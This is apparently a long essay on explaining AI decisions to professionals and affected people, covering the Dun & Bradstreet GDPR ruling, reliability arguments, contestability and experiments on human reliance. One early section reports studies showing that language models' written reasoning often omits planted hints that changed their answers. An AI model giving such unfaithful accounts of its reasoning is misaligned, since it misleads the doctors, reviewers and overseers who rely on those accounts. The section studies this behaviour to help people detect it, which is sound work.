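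Babic and Cohen have the better argument on this point, because a bank that is allowed to choose among acceptable reasons can hide an unacceptable one. Their criticism applies less well to counterfactuals that have been tested on the original model. They do not object in principle to letting people run a model with different inputs, and think it can have limited benefit. They also do not want to require interpretable models everywhere, because some opaque models are more accurate, but they tentatively support banning opaque models in some cases where democratic freedoms or fair procedure are at stake.

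### Testing language models' stated reasons

Many language models now write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, but this text may not accurately record how they reached the answer. Researchers can test this by planting a hint in a question. If the hint changes the answer, a faithful account should mention the hint.

In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) ran this test on 12 models with published weights. He asked each model 498 multiple-choice questions, first without a hint and then with hints that pointed to a wrong answer. One hint claimed that a Stanford professor favoured the answer, and another claimed that the model itself had chosen it in an earlier conversation. In 10,276 cases, the model switched to the wrong answer suggested by a written hint. Another language model then judged whether the reasoning had acknowledged the hint.

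The reasoning did so in 69.7% of these cases overall, but the rate for individual models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%. Larger models were not reliably better. The type of hint mattered a great deal:

| Hint | Share of cases in which the reasoning acknowledged it |
|---|---|
| The model gave this answer before | 35.5% |
| A professor believes this answer | 53.9% |
| A tag in the question gives this answer | 69.9% |
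| The automated grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone obtained this answer without authorisation | 79.4% |

The professor's opinion is the hint most like what a real case file contains, since a referral letter often includes a senior colleague's view. A doctor who asks a language model for a second opinion needs to know whether it has simply adopted that view. In Young's test, the models' reasoning failed to disclose this kind of influence nearly half the time.

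The professional may also see less than the researcher did, because many products display only the final answer or a summary of the reasoning. In a rougher count by keywords, Young found signs of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. The gap was largest for OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B, with 93% in the reasoning and none in the answers.

These percentages depend heavily on the method. A second way of classifying the same cases, which relied first on keywords, gave an overall rate of 82.6%. Young also cites a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues that found much lower rates, 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. Young found a rate of 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1, and he suggests that the gap is due to his more explicit hints, a possible update to the model and a broader standard for acknowledgement. Some answers may also have changed by chance,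 in which case there was no influence to report.

*Unspoken Hints* (2025) found that models often used a bare answer without mentioning it, but were more likely to discuss a hint in the form of an equation. This suggests that what a model leaves out depends on how much work the hint requires. That is a problem for reviewers, because a bare answer is easier to copy without thinking.

Stated reasoning can still be useful. A doctor can check each claim in it against the chart, and any mention of a dubious influence is valuable evidence. But she can't rule out such an influence just because the reasoning omits it. Newer models may do better or worse, and multiple-choice questions with planted hints are very different from a real case file.

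### Open systems without reasons, and reasons from closed systems

Openness and reasons occur in all four combinations.

| | Reasons for the output | No dependable reasons for the output |
|---|---|---|
| Open system | A law school that publishes a simple admissions formula | A language model with public weights, code and training data |
| Closed system | A bank's opaque loan tool that prints reasons for each rejection | A credit agency that withholds how it reached a score |

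Babic and Cohen's example of an open system with clear reasons is a hypothetical law school that admits everyone whose LSAT score divided by 100, plus grade average divided by 2, exceeds 3.5. An applicant with an LSAT score of 170 and a grade average of 3.4 gets 1.70 + 1.70 = 3.40. She can see from the published rule that she was rejected because her total was too low. She can also work out that she has to raise her grades, because even the maximum LSAT score of 180 would bring her only to 3.50. If her LSAT score stays at 170, she needs a grade average above 3.6.

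Openness does not guarantee that a model will disclose what influenced its answer. OLMo-3.1-32B-Think, one of the models in Young's study, is about as open as a model can be, since its developer, AI2, has released its data, code and weights. Yet when a hint changed the model's answer, its reasoning failed to acknowledge the hint about a fifth of the time, and its final answers mentioned the hint in only 1.3% of cases, by the keyword count.

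The bank's tool, by contrast, gives staff a short list of reasons for each rejection, but they can't see how it reached the decision or check whether the reasons are true. The credit agency discloses neither how its system works nor the reasons for its results, and its refusal to say more led to a ruling by the EU's highest court.

### The Dun & Bradstreet ruling

*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), decided by the Court of Justice of the European Union, concerned a mobile phone contract that cost only €10 a month. The phone company refused the contract to a customer, identified as CK, because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found her insufficiently creditworthy.

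CK wanted to know how the agency had reached this conclusion. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them. The Austrian data protection authority ordered the agency to give her this information. The agency went to court, arguing that it did not have to tell her more than it already had because of its trade secrets.

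She had received only a score and a statement that the agency had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". According to the Vienna court that later heard her case, this information even suggested that her credit standing was very good, which made the refusal harder to understand. An Austrian federal court ruled in her favour in 2019, but the agency provided nothing further and the city authorities declined to enforce the ruling.

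The Vienna court appointed an expert to work out what information the agency had to give her. His list included the personal data it had used, the mathematical formula, the value it had assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. To let her check this information, he added a list of scores that the same rule had produced in the six months before and after hers. The court then asked the Court of Justice what the GDPR required.

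The Court of Justice held that CK had a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. This is because the GDPR gives people the right to express their view on an automated decision and to contest it, which they can't do effectively without understanding the reasons for it. A page of coefficients might let a statistician reproduce CK's score, but it wouldn't help CK argue that the score was wrong.

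An adequate explanation has to let CK understand which of her data the agency used and how. The complexity of the calculation does not excuse the agency from providing one. The Court suggested that a counterfactual explanation, telling her how far the result would have changed with different data, might be enough, but it left that decision to the Vienna court. The agency also had to explain why its "equal weighting" produced a different result from the assessment it sent to the phone company.

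To give an invented example, the agency might write that it used her age, address and payment history, and that she would have passed if she had lived at her address for two years instead of three months. That would tell her what to dispute, especially if she had actually lived there for five years.

The agency can't avoid this duty just by invoking trade secrets. It must give the material it considers secret to the authority or court, which then weighs the competing interests and decides how much CK may see. Austrian law generally denied access whenever disclosure would compromise a trade secret, and the Court held that the GDPR rules out such a blanket exclusion.

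The words "actually applied" make faithfulness part of the legal standard. The judgment does not mention SHAP or LIME, but a company that relied on an imitation model could struggle to show that it had described the procedure it actually applied. A counterfactual tested on the real model seems safer. It would still be incomplete if CK suspected discrimination, because a change of address could have reversed the decision even if her sex had also counted against her.

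The ruling covers automated decisions as the GDPR defines them, a category the Court interpreted in its earlier SCHUFA ruling. It would probably not help the patient on the ward, because a doctor decides what to do about an alert.

### When professionals have to explain a machine's decision

The law requires the company to give an explanation, but an employee often has to deliver it. In *‘Let Me Explain’*, Mayer, van den Broek and Karačić (2025) studied professionals who had to present AI decisions they could not easily overrule. They used observation, interviews and company documents to follow loan consultants at a large German bank, seed sorters at a plant-breeding company, and recruiters at a consumer goods firm.

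Consultants at the bank used to decide on loans themselves and could approve a borderline customer at a higher interest rate. In 2017, management handed these decisions to an AI tool. Consultants entered the customer's data, and for each rejection the tool produced a page of bullet points that approximated its reasons. Some of these reasons made no sense to the consultants. One consultant described a customer whom the tool had rejected for an "unstable financial situation" despite an above-average income and no debts.

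The consultants responded by hiding the page from customers, keeping the screen turned away. They gave their own reasons instead, based on what had commonly led to rejections in the past. One found it convenient to blame new income thresholds caused by inflation or currency markets, and asked, "How should the customer know?" The consultants feared that customers would stop coming to them if they saw how little the consultants now decided.

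Mayer and colleagues watched a consultant tell a customer that his credit history was problematic. The customer replied that he had no outstanding debts. The consultant insisted that there must be a negative entry he didn't know about, and the customer gave up, still puzzled. Most customers applied for a loan only once or a few times over several years, and those who doubted an explanation tended to try another bank. The consultants therefore heard few complaints and kept explaining decisions this way.

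The other two groups saw the same clients regularly and behaved differently. The seed sorters at first explained their decisions with vague references to seed colour. Their clients, the company's supply chain managers, pushed back, and over time the sorters began to discuss the tool's output with them. The recruiters dealt with senior managers who considered themselves good judges of candidates, and prominently displayed the tool's graphs and personality scores. Across the three settings, clients understood and accepted decisions more readily when professionals learned what their clients needed and adapted their explanations.

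A client's acceptance is a poor test of an explanation, because a professional who adapts her reasons to the client may make a faithful explanation clearer or a false one more convincing. Regular contact helps mainly because the client can ask awkward questions and come back when the answers turn out to be wrong.

The tool produced an approximate account of its decision, and the bank's consultant gave customers a guess instead. A customer with a clean credit record may therefore spend his time looking for a negative entry that does not exist. If he used the GDPR to demand an explanation of the procedure actually applied to him, the consultant's guess would almost certainly not satisfy his request.

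## Whether professionals need transparency or explanations

The customer with the clean credit record needed the real reason for his rejection, but a professional may not need the reason behind a system's output. A doctor on a ward mostly wants to know whether to act on an alert, and some philosophers think she can judge that from a good test record without knowing how the system works.

### The reliability argument

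Doctors used aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and they still prescribe lithium without fully understanding why it helps. Alex John London drew on this feature of medicine in a 2019 paper on opaque AI, and Durán and Jongsma defended a similar view in 2021. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. Doctors are right to use some treatments whose mechanism nobody understands.
2. What justifies them is that the treatments have proved reliable in tests.
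3. Researchers can test AI systems in the same way.
4. So doctors may rely on a well-tested AI system that is neither open nor explainable.

London also warns that preferring an explainable system to a more accurate one can leave patients undiagnosed or send them for needless tests when the causes of a disease are not understood (quoted in Buijsman, 2026, *Accuracy is not all you need!*).

London's warning assumes that explainable systems are less accurate. Buijsman cites several studies that found no clear trade-off between explainability and accuracy, although others think the best medical systems tend to be opaque. A hospital can test this for a particular task by comparing an interpretable model with an opaque one. If they are equally accurate, London's warning is no reason to choose the opaque one.

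Durán and Jongsma hold that a system can do well on a technical test and still be unreliable. Their example is a system that predicts criminality from photographs of faces, which would be unreliable because experts have no reason to think that facial structure indicates criminality. But nobody can rule the system out on these grounds without knowing what its inputs are. A hospital also can't rely on a test record that it has never seen. The argument therefore depends on transparency about a system's purpose, inputs and testing, and the fourth step goes too far in dismissing openness altogether. The argument is really directed against the demand for a readable calculation or a reason for each output.

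The first premise is hard to dispute, since few people would stop taking paracetamol until someone explained how it works. But doctors who prescribe lithium, even if they may not know why it works, check the patient's blood regularly and know the signs of poisoning, so they can often tell when the drug is harming that patient. A doctor who knows only how often an alert is right has no similar way to tell when a particular alert is wrong.

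### When to overrule a reliable system

Suppose a system and a doctor each answer yes or no for 100 patients. The system is right 90% of the time and the doctor 80%, and their errors are independent.

| | Doctor right | Doctor wrong |
|---|---|---|
| System right | 72 | 18 |
| System wrong | 8 | 2 |

The doctor and the system disagree about 26 patients, and the system is right about 18 of those, or 69%. The doctor would get 90 cases right if she always deferred to the system, 85 on average if she settled each disagreement by tossing a coin, and 98 if she could always tell which of them was right.

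The reliability argument is strong for a doctor who can't tell the 8 patients she is right about from the 18 the system is right about. She should defer to the system, however confident she feels. To do better, she must pick the right side in more than 69% of the disagreements, and she can't use the system's average accuracy to tell which side is right in a given case. She has less to gain if she and the system make the same mistakes, as they may when both rely on the same faulty chart.

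An explanation could help the doctor choose. On the invented ward from earlier, 40 of 135 alerts are right, or about 30%. Suppose loose sensors set off 45 of the alerts. Those alerts are unrelated to the patients' condition, so about 2 of the 45 patients deteriorate, close to the ward's usual 5%. The other 90 alerts then include 38 correct ones, or 42%. If the doctor learns that a heart rate reading set off the alert, she can check the sensor and find out whether the patient's risk is nearer 4% or 42%.

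She gains this only if the explanation is faithful, and the hospital might do just as well with software that rejects readings from loose sensors. Krishnan, another defender of opaque systems, suggested in 2020 that professionals can reconcile their judgement with a system's if they know which features it considered. Buijsman doubts this because, in experiments, showing people the importance of each feature has done little to improve their decisions.

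### Testing the doctor and the system together

The third premise is that researchers can test AI in the same way as drugs, but the two kinds of test usually measure different things. A drug trial measures whether patients who receive the drug get better, whereas an accuracy test measures whether a model's outputs match the records. Even an accurate alert doesn't help anyone until someone acts on it.

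Buijsman accepts, for the sake of argument, that only outcomes matter. His main objection is that a system's accuracy doesn't determine outcomes, because people may ignore a good system or stop thinking when they have one. In one experiment he cites, recruiters with a more accurate system did worse than recruiters with a less accurate one.

A defender of reliability can answer by testing the doctor and the system together. Buijsman concedes that there is no outcome-based case against an opaque system if it still leads to better results. This answers the objection but makes the test much harder to pass. The result holds for the staffing, training and screen design in the trial, so a hospital with half as many nurses per patient can't assume it will get the same benefit.

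Buijsman also argues that explanations help people correct a decision process over time. When Tesla's software mistook the full moon for an orange traffic light, the cause was easy to guess, but many errors have less obvious causes. An engineer who knows what caused an error might be able to fix it directly. Buijsman admits that this may be partly wishful thinking, because the main way to correct a neural network is still to retrain it on different data.

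People can also find serious faults without explanations. Da Silva points out in *Explainability, Public Reason, and Medical Artificial Intelligence* that Obermeyer and colleagues identified racial bias in 2019 in a health-care algorithm that was not explainable. The algorithm used patients' expected costs as a stand-in for their medical needs, so it underestimated the needs of Black patients, on whom the health system spent less. Researchers could find the bias by comparing scores with patients' actual health. To understand the bias, they needed to know what the algorithm predicted, which is a matter of transparency.

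Da Silva imagines a tool that keeps performing well on varied populations and new data, and leads to better long-term health than the average clinician's advice. A SHAP analysis then gives an odd account of which inputs mattered. He would investigate further but keep the tool in use. That seems right if the test results are that good, but the same odd account would be a reason to stop using a tool with a short record from one hospital.

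Buijsman proposes changing what opaque systems are used for, so that professionals don't have to explain them. For example, Zhang and colleagues built a system for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that suggests possible diagnoses and the tests that would best reduce the uncertainty, instead of predicting whether the patient has sepsis. The doctor makes the diagnosis from test results she understands, and can explain it without mentioning the AI.

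Another of his examples is a health insurer whose system pays straightforward claims automatically and sends the rest to employees, who assess them without its help. Every customer whose claim is rejected can then get reasons from the employee who rejected it.

The opaque system still influences the outcome in both cases. A doctor may never consider a disease if the software doesn't suggest the test for it, and an insurer's system could send one group's claims to the slow queue more often than another's. But this design gives the professional a decision of her own to explain, which the loan consultants did not have.

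### Whether human reasons are any better

Demanding explanations from AI may also be unfair if people can't explain their own decisions. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018) argue in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* that regulators hold machines to a double standard. They quote a UK House of Lords committee that opposed using any AI system with a substantial effect on someone's life unless it could give a "full and satisfactory explanation". No loan officer or judge could meet that requirement if it meant describing what went on in their heads.

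There is plenty of evidence that the reasons people give for their decisions are unreliable. A judge may decide what outcome is fair and then search for a precedent to support it. Prejudicial publicity seems to affect judges much as it affects jurors, and appeal courts rarely overturn a trial judge's view of whether a witness was credible.

Zerilli and colleagues support a right to explanations of algorithmic decisions, but want them to resemble the explanations people give each other. If Mary stays at home on a Saturday night, we explain it by saying that she is saving for a house. A description of her neurons would not help. Similarly, a driver who pays a high insurance premium needs to know that night driving counted against him, and perhaps how much he would have had to cut back to get a lower price.

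They think the standard should depend on what is at stake, whether a person or an AI decides. They make an exception for AI that becomes much more accurate and less discriminatory than people, which regulators could probably hold to a stricter standard to get the best out of it.

This is a good argument against demanding a complete account of how a neural network works, but it only weakly supports accepting false reasons. If judges often conceal their motives, that could equally be a reason to check them more carefully. Zerilli and colleagues also welcome methods that explain a model by building a simpler model of it, and those methods have the same weakness as the court clerk's guess about why the judge had denied parole.

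Peters (2022), in *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons*, replies instead that people who give a reason tend to hold themselves to it afterwards. He discusses experiments in which people chose the more attractive of two faces. The experimenter then used sleight of hand to show them the face they had rejected and asked them to justify their choice. Most didn't notice the swap and sincerely explained a choice they had never made.

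Even if this shows that people invent their reasons, as sceptics claim, an invented reason can later become a real one. In follow-up studies, participants later chose the face they had defended. In a similar experiment on political opinions, the changed opinions persisted a week later, especially among participants who had given reasons.

Peters contrasts this with software that explains another model's predictions of reoffending. Suppose the software cites a prisoner's age when the model used ethnicity. The software has no effect on the model, so the explanation will stay wrong until a programmer corrects it. A parole official who cites age will expect criticism if she ignores age in the next case, so she has a reason to apply it consistently.

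The reply has limits, because the first prisoner still received a false account even if the person who gave it later acts consistently with it. Peters also accepts that people absorb prejudices and sometimes fail to act on the reasons they give. He knows of no study that directly compares how well human and AI explanations predict later decisions. Moreover, giving a reason can only commit someone to following it if they make the next decision. The German bank's loan consultants gave customers reasons for the tool's rejections, but they couldn't make the tool follow those reasons.

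Peters also describes a reply by Jocelyn Maclure, who concedes that individuals' reasoning is often opaque but points out that they rarely decide alone. Courts and other institutions check that reasoning through published rules, debate and appeals. Zerilli and colleagues think appeals are too restricted to do much about bias, but they grant that committee members have to justify their views to each other.

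### Reasons owed to people under power

Maclure's reply is part of a larger argument based on John Rawls's idea of public reason, which holds that people who exercise public power must justify it with reasons that those subject to it could accept. Da Silva reads Maclure's 2021 paper as concluding from this that organisations should have a legal duty to be able to explain and justify algorithmic decisions that affect people's wellbeing, rights and opportunities, even if the algorithm has a perfect test record.

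Kate Vredenburgh reaches a similar conclusion from what she calls informed self-advocacy. People need to understand an institution's rules to pursue their goals within it and to hold it to account for mistakes.

Da Silva answers that medicine already has institutions that supply the necessary reasons. Before an AI tool reaches a patient, it may have to get through clinical trials, ethics boards, a device regulator and a public funding body. The doctor then has to follow professional guidelines. Each step produces reasons for or against using the tool, and no step normally requires anyone to know how a treatment works.

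He gives the same answer about informed consent. Patients need to know a treatment's risks, benefits and alternatives, and probably that the AI is opaque. They don't need to know how the AI works, because requiring this would also prevent doctors from prescribing lithium, whose mechanism isn't fully understood.

Da Silva extends the argument to rationing, using a framework by Norman Daniels and James Sabin. The framework requires public decisions, relevant reasons that the people affected can be expected to accept, a chance to appeal, and regulation to guarantee all of this. He thinks an opaque system can meet these conditions. That is convincing for a decision to fund a tool but less convincing for a decision about a particular patient. Suppose a hospital gives its last intensive care bed to the patient with the highest risk score. It can publish and defend that rule, but the family of the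 patient who came second has little basis for an appeal if nobody can explain the score.

He mainly defends lower-risk tools, and admits that some tools escape parts of this review and that critics often find the standards too low. His answer therefore depends on how well a given tool has been reviewed.

It also works better in medicine than elsewhere. A patient can usually refuse a treatment, and she and her doctor want the same result. A benefits claimant can't take her claim to another government. If a system decides 100,000 claims and is right 98% of the time, it gets 2,000 wrong, and the law entitles each of those claimants to a correct decision regardless of the system's overall accuracy. The caseworker needs to know which rule the claimant failed to meet according to the system, because otherwise neither of them can show that it made a mistake.

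### Defending the decision, whatever produced it

Some philosophers would replace transparency with justifiability. They call a decision justifiable if someone can give reasons that show it is right, whether or not those reasons produced it.

A hospital could add a language model that reads the patient's chart and writes the best case for an urgent review. It might write that the patient's lactate has doubled since the morning, that she is breathing faster, and that hospital protocol calls for a senior doctor in these circumstances. The ward doctor can check each claim and, if all are true, should call the senior doctor, even if the alert model was responding to something else. A faithful explanation of the alert might be less useful, because the doctor could learn that the patient's postcode had raised the risk score and still not know whether the patient needed help.

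This would work well for correct alerts with visible signs behind them. The 95 false alerts are harder, because a fluent writer can find something worrying in almost any hospital chart. Supporters expect the case for a wrong output to contain errors that an expert can spot. That is plausible for crude errors, but a tired doctor may not spot subtle ones. Having the software argue both sides would be safer.

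The approach is weakest when the model has found a real pattern that nobody can yet put into words. The doctor then finds no good case for the alert in the chart and dismisses it, and the patient deteriorates. Hospitals buy opaque models partly to catch such patients. The approach also doesn't help the ten patients the model misses, because there is no alert to defend.

Justifiability can also hide unequal treatment, as with the imagined judge who cited lack of remorse only against Black defendants. Supporters want auditors to compare the reasons across many cases. This would be a check if doctors adopted the reasons as their own and had to stick to them, as Peters describes. The defences would be little better than the bank consultant's guess if software wrote a new one for each decision and nobody compared them.

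### Questioning and reshaping the system

*Shaping Our Tools* proposes contestability instead. Professionals should be able to question a system's output and change how the system behaves, as part of their normal work and not only through an appeal afterwards. The chapter takes three design principles from Hirsch and colleagues, who developed a system for assessing psychotherapists:

- Introduce the system in stages, with expert users who can give feedback.
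- Let users trace a prediction back through the measures behind it, so that they can dispute a particular step.
- Let users ask questions and record disagreements, and monitor the system for effects that appear only across many cases.

The chapter's main legal example is predictive coding, which lawyers use to find documents relevant to a lawsuit. Reading all of a company's documents may take too long, so lawyers label a sample as relevant or irrelevant. Software learns from the labels and ranks the rest, and the lawyers decide how far down the ranking to read.

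Suppose a company has 100,000 documents. Its lawyers read the top 10,000 and find 4,000 relevant ones. To estimate how many they missed, they read a random 1,800 of the remaining 90,000 and find 20 relevant documents (about 1.1%). This suggests that about 1,000 relevant documents remain, so the lawyers have found roughly 80% of the total. With a sample of this size, the true figure could plausibly be between about 72% and 87%.

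They then look at the 20 documents and notice that most refer to a disputed product by a code name that did not appear in the original sample. They label these documents, retrain the software and check the new ranking. They have found and corrected a fault without knowing how the software weighs each word. A list of the words that moved a document up the ranking might still have revealed the problem sooner. Explanations therefore remain useful alongside contestability, which lets professionals act on them.

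Professional norms and court rules already govern predictive coding, but *Shaping Our Tools* finds them limited. It argues that a contestable system would keep lawyers engaged during the work and reduce reliance on expensive legal remedies after something goes wrong. US law on medical software has a similar aim. Congress excluded some decision-support software from the definition of a medical device, on condition that professionals can independently review the basis for its recommendations and need not rely primarily on them.

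This is harder on a ward. The doctor could have an alert recalculated in seconds without a faulty reading, and she could record why she disagreed or ask for a different threshold. But she has only minutes, and she won't know for hours whether the patient would have deteriorated. A lawyer has weeks to improve a ranking and can usually tell whether a document is relevant by reading it.

Even then, her own treatment can make correct alerts look like false alarms. Suppose doctors respond to all 40 correct alerts and prevent 20 of the patients from deteriorating. Only 20 of the 135 alerts, or 15%, will then look correct in the records. If the hospital retrained the model on those records, the model would learn to stop warning doctors about patients like the 20 they saved.

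## What explanations do to professional judgement

A doctor can contest a wrong alert only if she suspects that it is wrong. The main practical argument for explanations is that they help her accept the system's correct outputs and reject its incorrect ones. Researchers have seldom tested this claim on people. Bug's *Samo 0,7 % objašnjive AI testirano na ljudima* reports on a review by MIT's Lincoln Laboratory of 18,254 papers on explainable AI from the past decade. Of these, 253 mentioned human evaluation, and only 126 (0.7%) supported their claims with tests on people. The reviewers had expected 30% to 40%.

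### Appropriate reliance

Many experiments measure how often people follow an AI system or how much they trust it. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), for example, defines reliance as the share of trials in which a person follows the AI's prediction, but measures accuracy separately. Higher reliance or trust does not show that an explanation helped, because a persuasive explanation of a wrong output also raises both.

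Suppose two doctors each review the 135 alerts from the invented ward, 40 of which are correct, and each calls the emergency team for 60 of the 135.

| | First doctor | Second doctor |
|---|---|---|
| Correct alerts she acts on (out of 40) | 36 | 18 |
| False alerts she acts on (out of 95) | 24 | 42 |
| All alerts she acts on | 60 | 60 |

Both doctors agree with the system 44% of the time. But the first accepts 90% of the correct alerts and only 25% of the false ones. The second accepts correct and false alerts at almost the same rate (45% and 44%), so she is barely better than chance at telling them apart.

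Appropriate reliance means accepting correct outputs and rejecting incorrect ones, and measuring it requires counting both kinds of error. A person who accepts wrong outputs relies on the system too much, and a person who rejects correct ones relies on it too little. If a question has more than two possible answers, rejecting the wrong one isn't enough, because the person still has to find the right one. Her overall accuracy is then

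accuracy = p × a + (1 − p) × r

where p is the share of the AI's outputs that are correct, a is the share of those that she accepts, and r is the share of the AI's wrong outputs that she replaces with the right answer. A good explanation should raise a, r or both.

An explanation can raise a reviewer's overall accuracy while making her worse at catching the AI's errors, which is a problem if catching them is her job. Suppose an AI system is right 90% of the time, and an explanation raises a, the share of correct outputs she accepts, from 80% to 90% but lowers r, the share of wrong outputs she corrects, from 50% to 10%. Her accuracy rises from 77% to 82%, but in 1,000 cases the number of AI errors she misses rises from 50 to 90.

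### Written reasons in an innovation contest

Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025), in *The Narrative AI Advantage*, tested how written reasons for an AI's recommendations affect people screening real applications. MIT Solve, which funds social enterprises, had to choose which entries to its 2024 health contest would get a full review. The researchers took 48 entries and asked GPT-4 to recommend passing or failing each one. Then 228 people screened entries with no AI, with the recommendation alone, or with the recommendation and a rationale for each criterion. Each person worked under two of the three conditions, with a countdown of two and a half minutes per entry.

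Screeners agreed with the AI 73% of the time when they saw only its recommendation and 75% when they also saw a rationale. Screeners working without AI never saw the recommendation but reached the same decision 54% of the time, so that figure measures how often screeners agree with the AI without relying on it.

On these averages, the rationale seems to have made almost no difference. The results look different when broken down by what the AI recommended.

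| AI's recommendation | Agreement without seeing it | Agreement with recommendation only | Agreement with recommendation and rationale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 78% | 88% | 88% |
| Fail on a factual criterion, such as having a prototype | 59% | About 80% | About 80% |
| Fail on a matter of judgement, such as overall quality | 24% | 44% | 56% |

The rationale persuaded people most on matters of judgement, where they had been least inclined to agree with the AI and had the fewest facts to check it against.

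The screeners' agreement with the AI doesn't show that they were right to be persuaded. The researchers had set the AI's threshold to reject more than half of the entries, and it passed 42%, while unaided screeners passed 68%. In a supplementary analysis based on outside judges' ratings, screeners who saw only the recommendation selected better entries than either of the other groups.

A 2026 revision of the study compared the screeners' decisions with those of four experts and reached a similar conclusion. According to *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, an account by the consultancy Okoone, the recommendation alone brought screeners' decisions closer to the experts', but adding a rationale removed the improvement. Screeners who read rationales let through fewer weak entries but rejected many more that the experts thought should advance. Wright (2026), in *AI explanations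 may do more harm than good*, quotes the researchers as saying that the rationales were "substituting persuasive text for independent verification".

Both of these accounts describe all 228 screeners as experienced, but 156 were community screeners, mostly students. The other 72 were MIT Solve staff, reviewers and affiliates. Lane and colleagues found similar effects in both groups when the AI recommended rejection, so expertise doesn't seem to have protected screeners. The time limit probably matters more, because a screener with two and a half minutes can read a rationale or study the entry, but can't do much of both. Screeners who had a rationale and clicked around an entry more were more likely to overrule a rejection on factual grounds, although they may have clicked more because they already disagreed.

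### Explanations that should expose bias

An explanation ought to be especially useful when a model relies on something irrelevant, such as the ruler in the skin photographs. A 2023 experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, published in the medical journal JAMA, tested this with 457 US clinicians. They diagnosed written cases of acute respiratory failure, some with help from a deliberately biased model that, for instance, favoured pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over. Some clinicians also saw which parts of the chest X-ray had influenced the model.

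Without AI, the clinicians' accuracy was 73%. The normal model raised it by 2.9 percentage points without explanations and 4.4 points with them. The biased model lowered it by 11.3 points without explanations and 9.1 points with them. The explanations recovered only about a fifth of the lost accuracy, and that difference could easily have been due to chance. Highlighting part of an X-ray helps a clinician notice a model's error only if she can recognise that the highlighted area is irrelevant.

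Words are easier to interpret than highlighted patches, but they can also mislead. Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues had an AI system guess from online biographies whether people were teachers or professors, and participants could overrule it. Some participants saw explanations that highlighted job-related words, some saw ones that highlighted gender-related words, and others saw no explanation. ScienceBlog's *AI Decision Explanations May Not Improve Human Oversight, Study Finds* reports that participants were 4.5 percentage points more likely to overrule the AI when the explanation highlighted gender. These decisions were no more accurate than those of people who saw job-related words, and neither kind of explanation improved on having none.

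Participants reacted to the gendered words because they suspected bias, according to *When Should Humans Override AI?*, an account from Texas McCombs, at De-Arteaga's university. The suspicion was reasonable, but a model can use gender and still be right about a particular person. It can also be biased through job-related words that are more common in men's biographies. Participants who saw only job-related words often assumed that the AI was free of gender bias. A company could therefore reduce objections by changing which words its software highlights.

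In one study, human resources professionals assessed CVs and then selected candidates, using AI that varied in its reliability and explanations. OwnYourAI's *Critical Thinking in AI-Assisted Deontologically-Governed Professional Decision-Making*, a vendor's summary, reports that short explanations encouraged participants to reason for themselves when the AI was reliable, whereas full accounts of its reasoning sometimes replaced their own. Reliability had more influence than explanations. When it was unclear whether the AI was reliable, participants scored 2.58 for analytical reasoning and 0.87 for appropriate reliance. When it was obviously unreliable, they scored 0.48 and 0.13, apparently because they stopped evaluating it.

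These figures deserve caution because the summary gives no sample sizes and describes higher appropriate reliance as "higher alignment", which could mean little more than agreement with the AI. The finding about short explanations is still plausible. A recruiter who reads only that a candidate lacks management experience has to look at the CV to decide whether that is true and whether it matters. After reading three fluent paragraphs on the same candidate, the recruiter may think both questions are already answered.

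### Visual puzzles and logic questions

Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, counted both kinds of error. They began with 27 people who solved visual puzzles by inferring the missing panel in a pattern. Each person answered alone, then saw the AI's answer, and then saw an explanation. Accuracy rose from 37% to 50% after they saw the AI's answer and was 49% after the explanation. Their confidence, on a five-point scale, barely changed after they saw the answer (3.66 to 3.61) but rose to 3.81 after the explanation.

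The researchers then compared different kinds of support, with 20 people in each group. Each participant answered ten questions, and the AI answered six of them correctly. One experiment used visual puzzles, and another used logic questions from the LSAT law school test. The table shows the main results. Because the AI's accuracy was always 60%, the formula above gives the third figure in each row from the first two.

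| Task and support | Correct AI answers accepted | Wrong AI answers corrected | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual puzzles, AI explanation | 84.2% | 16.2% | 57.0% |
| Visual puzzles, stated probabilities | 75.8% | 37.5% | 60.5% |
| Logic questions, answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Logic questions, stated probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Logic questions, expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
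| Logic questions, AI explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

On the visual puzzles, people who read AI explanations corrected a total of about 13 of the 80 wrong answers they saw, while people who saw probabilities corrected 30. The first version of the paper, titled "The Persuasion Paradox", argued that fluent explanations increase confidence and reliance, but the researchers withdrew that framing in August 2026, according to SmarterArticles' *When AI Should Not Explain Itself* (2026). The revised paper reports that the differences in error correction between the four kinds of support fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.055). The explanation and probability groups also saw answers from different AI systems, which may account for some of the gap.

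The logic results are stronger and in the opposite direction. AI explanations helped people accept more correct answers and catch more wrong ones, as advocates of explanations would expect. Only this group did better than the AI alone, but they still missed more than half of its errors. Solving test questions in an experiment is also quite different from practising law.

The difference between the tasks probably arises because explanations of logic questions are easier to check. They refer to sentences on the same page, so a reader can compare each step with the text. An explanation of a visual puzzle may describe a shape that rotates from panel to panel, and the reader more or less has to solve the puzzle to check it.

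### The cost of checking

Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues at Stanford turned this idea into a general account of why explanations often fail. In their view, people who rely too much on AI often choose to do so, weighing the effort of checking an output against what they would gain by it. Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* gives the example of an earlier reading comprehension experiment in which participants could either do the task themselves or study the AI's summary and explanation. Both were equally hard, so people accepted the AI's answer without doing either.

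The trade-off can be written as a rule. Checking is worthwhile for the reviewer if

e × d × L > C

where e is the chance that the output is wrong, d is the chance that checking would reveal the error, L is what an undetected error would cost the reviewer, and C is the cost of checking.

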